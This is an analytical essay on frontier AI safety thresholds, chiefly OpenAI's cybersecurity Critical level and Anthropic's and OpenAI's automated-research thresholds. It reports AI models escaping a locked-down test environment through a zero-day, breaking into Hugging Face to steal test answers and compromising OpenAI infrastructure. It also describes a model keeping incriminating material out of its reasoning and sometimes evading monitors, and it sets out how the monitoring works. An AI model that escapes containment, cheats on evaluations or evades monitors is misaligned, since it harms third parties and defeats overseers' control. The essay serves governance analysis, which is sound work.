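OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. A model meets the exploit condition if, when equipped with tools, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world ..." and do so "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. A model meets the attack condition if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets when given only a general goal.

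Almost every word of the exploit condition leaves room for argument.

"All severity levels" refers to how much an exploit lets an attacker do. A model that can produce the most severe exploits, such as those that give control of the kernel (the core of an operating system), can presumably produce milder ones. In practice, then, the question is whether a model must demonstrate the most severe kind before it counts as Critical.

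"Many" could mean three systems or thirty. It's also unclear whether three browsers would count as three systems or as one kind of system.

Software is "hardened" when its makers or users have added defences against attack, and it can be hardened to different degrees. OpenAI's High level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The Critical level omits "reasonably", so its targets should presumably be tougher, but OpenAI doesn't list the defences they must have. It is also unclear which systems count as "critical". The risk OpenAI describes alongside the threshold involves military and industrial systems, and a browser is important in a different way from the controls of a power station.

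"Without human intervention" can't be entirely literal, because someone has to start the model and tell it what to do. The attack condition is clearer on this point because it lets a person supply only a "high level desired goal". But the word "novel" in that condition is ambiguous, since it might or might not cover a new combination of familiar techniques.

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI has written the standard down. A separate passage requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The framework, last updated in April 2025, describes a High standard in an appendix but leaves the Critical standard to be written later. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again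 before any of its models reached Critical.

### February 2026: "in conjunction with"

The first public dispute was about the lower level, High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Safety experts soon accused the company of skipping a safeguard that the High level required (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The safeguard was protection against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or otherwise works against their intentions.

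The safeguards column in the framework's table of thresholds lists this protection for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition. A sentence in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI argued that, because of this phrase, the protection was necessary only if a model with High cyber capability could also operate independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that it could do so.

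The reading is possible, since the safeguards are meant to address the risk described beside them. But it takes a condition from the description of a harm and applies it to a list of duties that doesn't include it. It also makes the duty depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had classed as a subject for further research and given no threshold. A model could then be exempt from a requirement because it hadn't demonstrated an ability that OpenAI had not yet decided how to judge.

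Another table in the framework is also ambiguous. Next to long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response if a model is High or Critical in any category. That could mean any such model, or only one that also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI could have clarified this with a one-line amendment but left the text unchanged.

### July 2026: the Hugging Face breach

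Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment. According to Nolan, they were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. They used a zero-day to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

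Several outside experts told Nolan that this looked like the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it would put Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the system met the threshold on a plain reading, since it had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

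Johnson also gave the best argument for the other side. The exploit condition requires exploits of all severity levels, and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. The threshold might require something like control of an operating system's kernel. The word "many" also favors OpenAI, because the models broke into the systems of only two companies.

These points don't help with the attack condition, which has no requirement about severity or number. The models had a general goal, to do well on a test, and on their own they devised an attack that achieved it. The open questions are whether the strategy was novel and whether the targets were hardened. OpenAI could argue that the targets weren't hardened, but it would then be conceding that it used an unhardened environment to test models built to find security flaws.

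OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. It did not explain which part of the Critical threshold the models in the July incident did not meet.

The breach also weakened OpenAI's position in the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition OpenAI had relied on. Johnson asked where the safeguards were now. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

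This is a general weakness of capability thresholds. If a framework adds safeguards after a test has shown what a model can do, the test itself runs without them, and a test of hacking ability works best with the model's safeguards turned down. OpenAI learned how capable the models were through an accident.

### August and September 2026: Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face breach. It announced the next day that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Under the framework, being unable to rule out a capability does not count as reaching the threshold, so the announcement did not by itself trigger the halt. It did trigger a weaker rule, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

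The extra safeguards included isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns before.

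On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail about what OpenAI had paused. The main pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical and reported what had restarted. The table combines the two accounts with the announcement of 7 August.

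| Work | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July breach | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | After the July breach | After two weeks, at a smaller scale |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | As each part complied; much was still paused on 18 August |
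| The large reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level and two days after determining that Astra had reached it. It initially gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

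### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is one of OpenAI's most striking results, but also one of its weakest. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort, which under the scoring rules means it fully succeeded at least once in five attempts on every flaw.

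The test is now saturated, and OpenAI suspects that the result was inflated because Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. Even without this contamination, the test would not match the threshold's exploit condition, which concerns flaws that nobody has told the model about. The test gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it.

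OpenAI therefore built a fresh set of 20 severe V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra exploited them at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. This result largely answers the worry about contamination, but 20 flaws is a small sample, so a measured success rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. All 20 flaws are also in V8, so the test can't show that Astra can attack many systems. The most telling result, which OpenAI hadn't set out to measure, was that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

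Other tests cover a wider range of targets. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, ran two of those below.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 program files function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those OpenAI uses internally, nearly all through unknown flaws | 10 | 1 |
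| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out 10 long attack scenarios (solved at least once) | 9 | 6 |

Astra's scores show that it is much better than Sol, but not how much better a model must be to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI sets a cut-off score for each of its biology tests but describes none for its cybersecurity tests. It had also just retired the two tests it used for the High level because they were saturated, along with a third cybersecurity test.

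The case for Critical depends mostly on assessments by OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and the source code of widely used, hardened products, and let it run up to 64 helper agents at once. The experts checked its work and watched for danger but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them to take control beyond the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

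These results come close to the wording of the exploit condition, and the second meets the stricter reading of "all severity levels" that Johnson raised in July, since the exploit worked against the kernel. It is less clear whether Astra worked "without human intervention", because the experts noticed that the browser was the wrong version and told Astra to try again on the right one. This seems to me more like correcting the test than helping with the attack, but someone determined to keep a model below the threshold could call it intervention.

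The words "many" and "hardened" are harder to apply. OpenAI reports detailed results for only one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, which makes "many" easier to defend. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

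The two sets of results may be compatible. OpenAI's experts let Astra work for up to 41 hours with dozens of helpers, so they may have drawn out more of its ability. The ordinary public release of a browser may also not count as "fully hardened". The framework requires only "hardened", and a browser that its makers have spent years defending seems a fair example. Someone who thinks the word should mean the best-defended systems in existence could conclude from the same evidence that Astra was still High.

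OpenAI's summary of its finding is looser than the threshold. OpenAI says Astra can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This follows the exploit condition, though OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met. The summary omits the phrase about severity and the requirement that the systems be critical. These changes make the threshold easier to reach, so OpenAI was at least resolving the doubts in favour of caution. It had not visibly done so for the models that broke into Hugging Face.

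### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not keep its promise to halt further development, because it never stopped all development of Astra. It continued smaller-scale training and testing under tighter controls, and it restarted the large training run four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI was pausing some work but not stopping.

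The best-known pause is also poor evidence that the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. In September, it said it had paused for two weeks after the breach to secure its training systems. Neither post gives a start date, so the pause may have begun before anyone at OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds to the uncertainty by quoting the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

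The text nevertheless gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and it lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Until 1 September, OpenAI's position was that Astra might be Critical. By the time it made the determination, it had new security requirements in place, so the condition for ending a halt was already met. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it has cited the delays as proof that it is willing to slow down.

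If this defence is right, a developer can avoid ever having to halt by finishing its safeguards before it makes the determination. That isn't necessarily bad, because the halt exists to ensure that safeguards come first, and OpenAI did impose real restrictions during the 25 days in between. But the developer decides when to make the determination, so it also decides whether the halt ever takes effect. A company less cautious than OpenAI was in August could keep training while it gathered more evidence. A deadline for the determination would help, and so would applying the halt as soon as the developer can no longer rule out Critical.

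OpenAI made all the decisions itself; Irregular supplied evidence but had no vote. OpenAI confirms that its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for Astra's release, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, a committee of the board oversees such decisions.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the breach, OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind the process. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

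### A standard written after the crossing

OpenAI drew up its safeguards for Critical models after Astra showed signs of Critical ability but before the formal determination. Some of this work began in response to the Hugging Face breach. After 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored.

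The company also reports progress with the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

Without a published standard, it is hard to judge whether this is enough for a Critical model. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model's training failed to stop about one attempt in twelve, and OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to catch those. One layer monitors the model's written reasoning, but Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning. It could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its report that an absence of failures in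 its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

These results are hard to judge by the phrase "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that even the High standard was "super vague", and that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. For Critical, outsiders have a list of the measures OpenAI took and its conclusion that they were sufficient, but no standard for judging them.

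OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it reached this point. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 18 August, with Astra already under restrictions, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. When it declared Astra Critical two weeks later, the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

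At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement-learning run. This would avoid much of the argument about Astra, because the requirement would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that monitoring now covered most internal and external uses of OpenAI's models.

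OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The framework therefore still contains the promise to halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, even though the company released a Critical model three months earlier. OpenAI evidently thinks it has met this condition for cybersecurity, but nobody outside the company can look up the standard and check whether the next model meets it.

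## Automated AI research: thresholds that measure the pace of progress

The thresholds for biology and cybersecurity describe what someone could do with a model, or what the model could do alone. For automated AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI also use thresholds that depend on how fast AI is improving. A developer can test a model's knowledge of virology or its ability to attack a browser, but testing a single model can't show that overall progress has sped up. The developer has to measure progress over months, compare it with an earlier or hypothetical rate, and judge how much of the difference AI caused.

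Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about automated AI research because it would leave less time to deal with other risks. Anthropic thinks it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks would appear faster than its staff could identify and control them.

### From self-copying to entry-level research

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The nearest equivalent concerned autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without people. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't yet have to apply them. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the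 threats, and had since concluded that the abilities the threshold described did not call for ASL-3.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can "significantly advance AI development". This phrase could cover anything from doing a junior researcher's work to transforming the field, and in March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. At the lower threshold, Anthropic was more worried about sabotage by AI systems working inside the company than about theft of the model. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

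Within a year, the lower threshold had become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company had found with both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This is to be expected, because a junior researcher's job includes deciding what to try next and noticing when a result looks wrong, and programming tasks mostly don't test those skills.

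When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore analysed much the same risks for Opus 4.6 as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. As with ASL-3 in biology, it did so without settling whether the model had crossed it. The Opus 4.6 decision was still the most recent determination about automated research on Anthropic's policy page in late May 2026.

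### "Two years in one"

Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version has no threshold for entry-level research, and the risk of sabotage now falls under the separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The research threshold concerns AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams. In principle, that threshold includes research on energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what its models do well.

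In the February text, Anthropic described the acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI as a whole was improving twice as fast or that each researcher was twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the former.

The choice made a large difference. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic achieve. On the reading that Anthropic rejected, the company might therefore have crossed its threshold by July. On the reading it chose, the extra code may speed up progress only slightly if researchers spend most of their time waiting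 for experiments to run.

### The test since July 2026

Anthropic rewrote the test again on 8 July 2026. A model can now cross the threshold in either of two ways.

A model meets the substitution condition if it could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. For example, if those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count. Nobody can test this directly without removing the staff, so the company has to judge it from how models perform on smaller tasks.

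The words "fully" and "entire set" also make the substitution condition very hard to meet. If models did 95% of the research work almost instantly, and people took as long as before to do the other 5%, research could go up to 20 times as fast. The condition would still not be met, because Anthropic would still need people.

The pace condition covers this gap. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities improving at twice the rate of each of two baselines. One is the rate it would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such a contribution, sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to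 bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Growth of 18-fold, twice the usual multiple, would equal only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

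In the same example, if computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. An AI that speeds up only algorithms must therefore triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Anthropic makes the related point that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

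### When AI only keeps the pace steady

In April, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Under that wording, progress could count as doubled even if it continued at its usual pace. This would happen if human research slowed to half its usual rate, perhaps because the easy ideas were gone, and AI made up the difference.

The table applies the three wordings from 2026 to this case and two others, using invented numbers. The fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much is assumed to be 10 points a year on some index of capability, and the pace from 2018 to 2024 is assumed to be the same. The last three columns show whether the pace counts as doubled, regardless of the cause.

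| Case | Expected pace without AI's help | Actual pace | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown in human research | 5 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| A bigger computing budget does most of the work | 15 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| AI doubles an otherwise steady pace | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic decided in July that AI's help should not count toward the threshold when it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If the two keep cancelling out, there is a strong argument for expecting the current pace to continue. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

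Such a loop accelerates only if each generation of models speeds up research by a larger factor than the amount of research needed for the next generation grows. Suppose each generation takes twice as much research as the last. If each new generation also makes research 2.5 times as fast, and the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and progress accelerates. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the next two take 16 and 21 months. AI helps a great deal in both cases, but only the first leads to the runaway acceleration that Anthropic is worried about. This is why the July wording requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, while the April wording had only "could".

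The revision fixes the problem it was meant to fix, but other dangers don't depend on acceleration. The safeguards that Anthropic recommends at this threshold are also meant to protect against theft by states, malicious employees and AI with dangerous goals. In the first row of the table, AI is responsible for half of all progress. A state that stole the model would gain a great deal, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere with research, even though the overall pace of progress had not increased. The separate threshold for misaligned AI covers some of this. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, and these thresholds would cover more.

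A harder problem is that nobody can observe how fast progress would be without AI's help. Anthropic could ask researchers how much slower they would be without it, but people often judge this poorly. It could take AI tools away from some teams, but those teams would still benefit from ideas and software that colleagues had produced with AI. Extending the old trend is easy, but it ignores the slowdown that prompted the July revision.

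The historical baseline is easier to look up, though Anthropic still has to decide when AI's contribution became "significant". A later date can bring faster years into the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Much depends on the threshold, including the outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

### OpenAI's two levels

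OpenAI has tracked self-improvement as a separate category since April 2025, when it split up an older category called Model Autonomy. It justified the change by citing the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in AI capabilities, although its criteria for tracking a capability include that the capability be measurable.

A model reaches the High level if its effect on productivity equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. It wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by then, but the only specific safeguard that High triggers is tighter security.

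At Critical, a model can fully automate AI research, and the same halt applies as in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It also reaches this level if it meets the lagging indicator, which is bringing about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must also be sustainable "for several months".

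OpenAI uses researcher productivity for its lower level and the pace of progress for its higher one. Productivity is easier to study because OpenAI can observe its own researchers. But the 2024 baseline will become harder to use as researchers forget how they worked before AI tools existed and the company hires people who never worked there without them.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra below High

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement. In September, OpenAI gave Astra the same rating, although Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The evidence comes from a set of tests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, models had saturated one older test, and OpenAI had found that another contained questions that models couldn't solve under test conditions.

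The test closest to daily research work contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six involve finding misbehaving models or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High and a meaningful improvement over Sol. With only 41 bugs, the score is compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%.

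Astra also did well at writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. In a test called NanoGPT, it had to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution cuts the time by 72%. Astra beat Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on this scale doesn't show that a model can design and run the training of a leading model. The remaining tests involve improving small open models within five hours and solving 72 machine-learning competition problems.

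The High level concerns the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, which none of these tests measures. A model that fixes fewer than four-fifths of the hardest bugs could still help them more than a mid-career assistant would, because it works at any hour and the company can run hundreds of copies. Researchers might also get less help than expected from a model that passes every test, if they had to spend their time checking its work.

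OpenAI's staff have sometimes sounded more impressed by its models than its ratings would suggest. The Decoder reports that a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI rated below High, a fairly loose prompt and had it post-train the smaller model Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. At a presentation about this, OpenAI's Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might once have done such work and that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

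Both statements can be true. The prompt covered training settings, the choice of chips, launch scripts and checks on the run, so a person had already made some of the decisions. A single success also shows what a model can sometimes do, while the High level depends on the model's effect across all of a company's research.

Data on everyday use support the lower rating. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. The comparison uses time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Real research tasks are messier than test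 tasks, so a model that scores well on tests may help much less with research than its scores imply.

### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* made the best-developed case against the Critical level. Its main objection is that both indicators would trigger too late. The leading indicator applies only once a model is already better at AI research than the best people, which leaves no time to prepare. The lagging indicator requires a fivefold pace of progress for several months, and a great deal can happen in that time.

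The post takes "several" to mean six months and assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold and stays there. Six months at that pace is 2.5 years of progress, which the post rounds up to about three. Seven months would produce 35 months of progress, or nearly three years. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months of progress.

The estimate is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. If the pace instead rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, it would average three times normal, and that year would produce three years of progress at the normal pace before the "several months" began. Another six months at five times the normal pace would bring the total to 5.5 years. Anthropic requires only a doubling, and it can act when it expects one, without waiting for the doubling to last.

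The post also objects that OpenAI can't measure what it has promised to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. To show how uncertain such measurements are, the post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, where measurement is worse.

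This objection is weaker against OpenAI than the post suggests, because a fivefold speed-up is larger than a threefold uncertainty. A doubling is smaller than that uncertainty and could easily be missed, so the measurement problem is worse for Anthropic's lower threshold, which the post treats as the better one. A developer that wants to act early has to act on small changes, which are the hardest to tell from noise.

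Two further complaints are about how much OpenAI decides for itself. In its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

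As a fix, the post proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it at a 50% success rate, passes two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. An independent body would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The hope was that, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, this would leave about two years to prepare.

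This would be a clearer rule, but "two months" is ambiguous. It could mean about 350 hours of full-time work or more than 1,400 hours of calendar time. At that doubling time, the difference amounts to about seven months of warning. Long horizons are also hard to measure, because testers need tasks that take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

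None of the few replies to the post defended OpenAI. One commenter thought developers should stop immediately, since each new model makes a later pause harder. The post's author agreed this would be ideal but thought a red line in the future was more politically acceptable than one today.

OpenAI can reasonably demand stronger evidence for a halt than for other safeguards, because a halt is the most drastic response in its framework. Requiring several months at the faster pace also prevents one unusually good release from triggering a halt. OpenAI can also act without waiting for the lagging indicator, since a forecast that a model will reach Critical is enough to require extra safeguards, as it was for Astra in cybersecurity. But acting early then depends on the forecast, for which OpenAI has set no numbers. The step from High, where it must tighten security, to Critical, where it must halt,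 is also very large, and an intermediate level at double the normal pace would answer much of the criticism.

### A sevenfold acceleration

These definitions had their first serious test in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed this loss as a measure that developers could compare with one another and use in shared safety standards.

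*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the faster rate held for nine months, the loss would fall more than it had in the previous three years.

The sevenfold speedup is more than the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's threshold and much more than the twofold speedup in Anthropic's. If pretraining loss were the agreed measure of progress, OpenAI would have met the speed requirement in its own Critical level, and probably the requirement to sustain that speed for several months. But both companies' thresholds also depend on what caused the speedup, and there is a good explanation in which AI plays little part.

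gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company could then have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used computing power it had built up in the meantime. The largest training runs take perhaps three or four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

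This explanation fits the timing. It also suggests that the sevenfold figure is too high, because the earlier rate comes from a period when pretraining at OpenAI had stalled. OpenAI's Critical level is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a single year, 2024, as its baseline. Anthropic's July wording protects against it better because it compares progress with the fastest pace sustained over three generations, so a lull can't set the baseline.

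But gw's account doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI, which could have helped turn two years of accumulated ideas into working code within months. Anthropic's test requires only that the doubling be plausibly due in substantial part to automation. A competing explanation therefore shows that a company is below the threshold only if it makes a substantial role for AI implausible.

### When the measures disagree

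Pretraining loss also misses some of the most important progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Pretraining loss would probably have shown little of the step from o1 to o3, which is OpenAI's example of a generational improvement.

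Scores like these come from indexes that combine results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 19 months of progress, with almost no change in loss. A limit based on loss alone would therefore give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a danger that Lorica says Anthropic has also raised.

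Loss can also break sharply from its trend while index scores do not, as happened with OpenAI's recent models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text less well can partly compensate by writing out more reasoning before it answers, so two models with very different losses may get similar scores.

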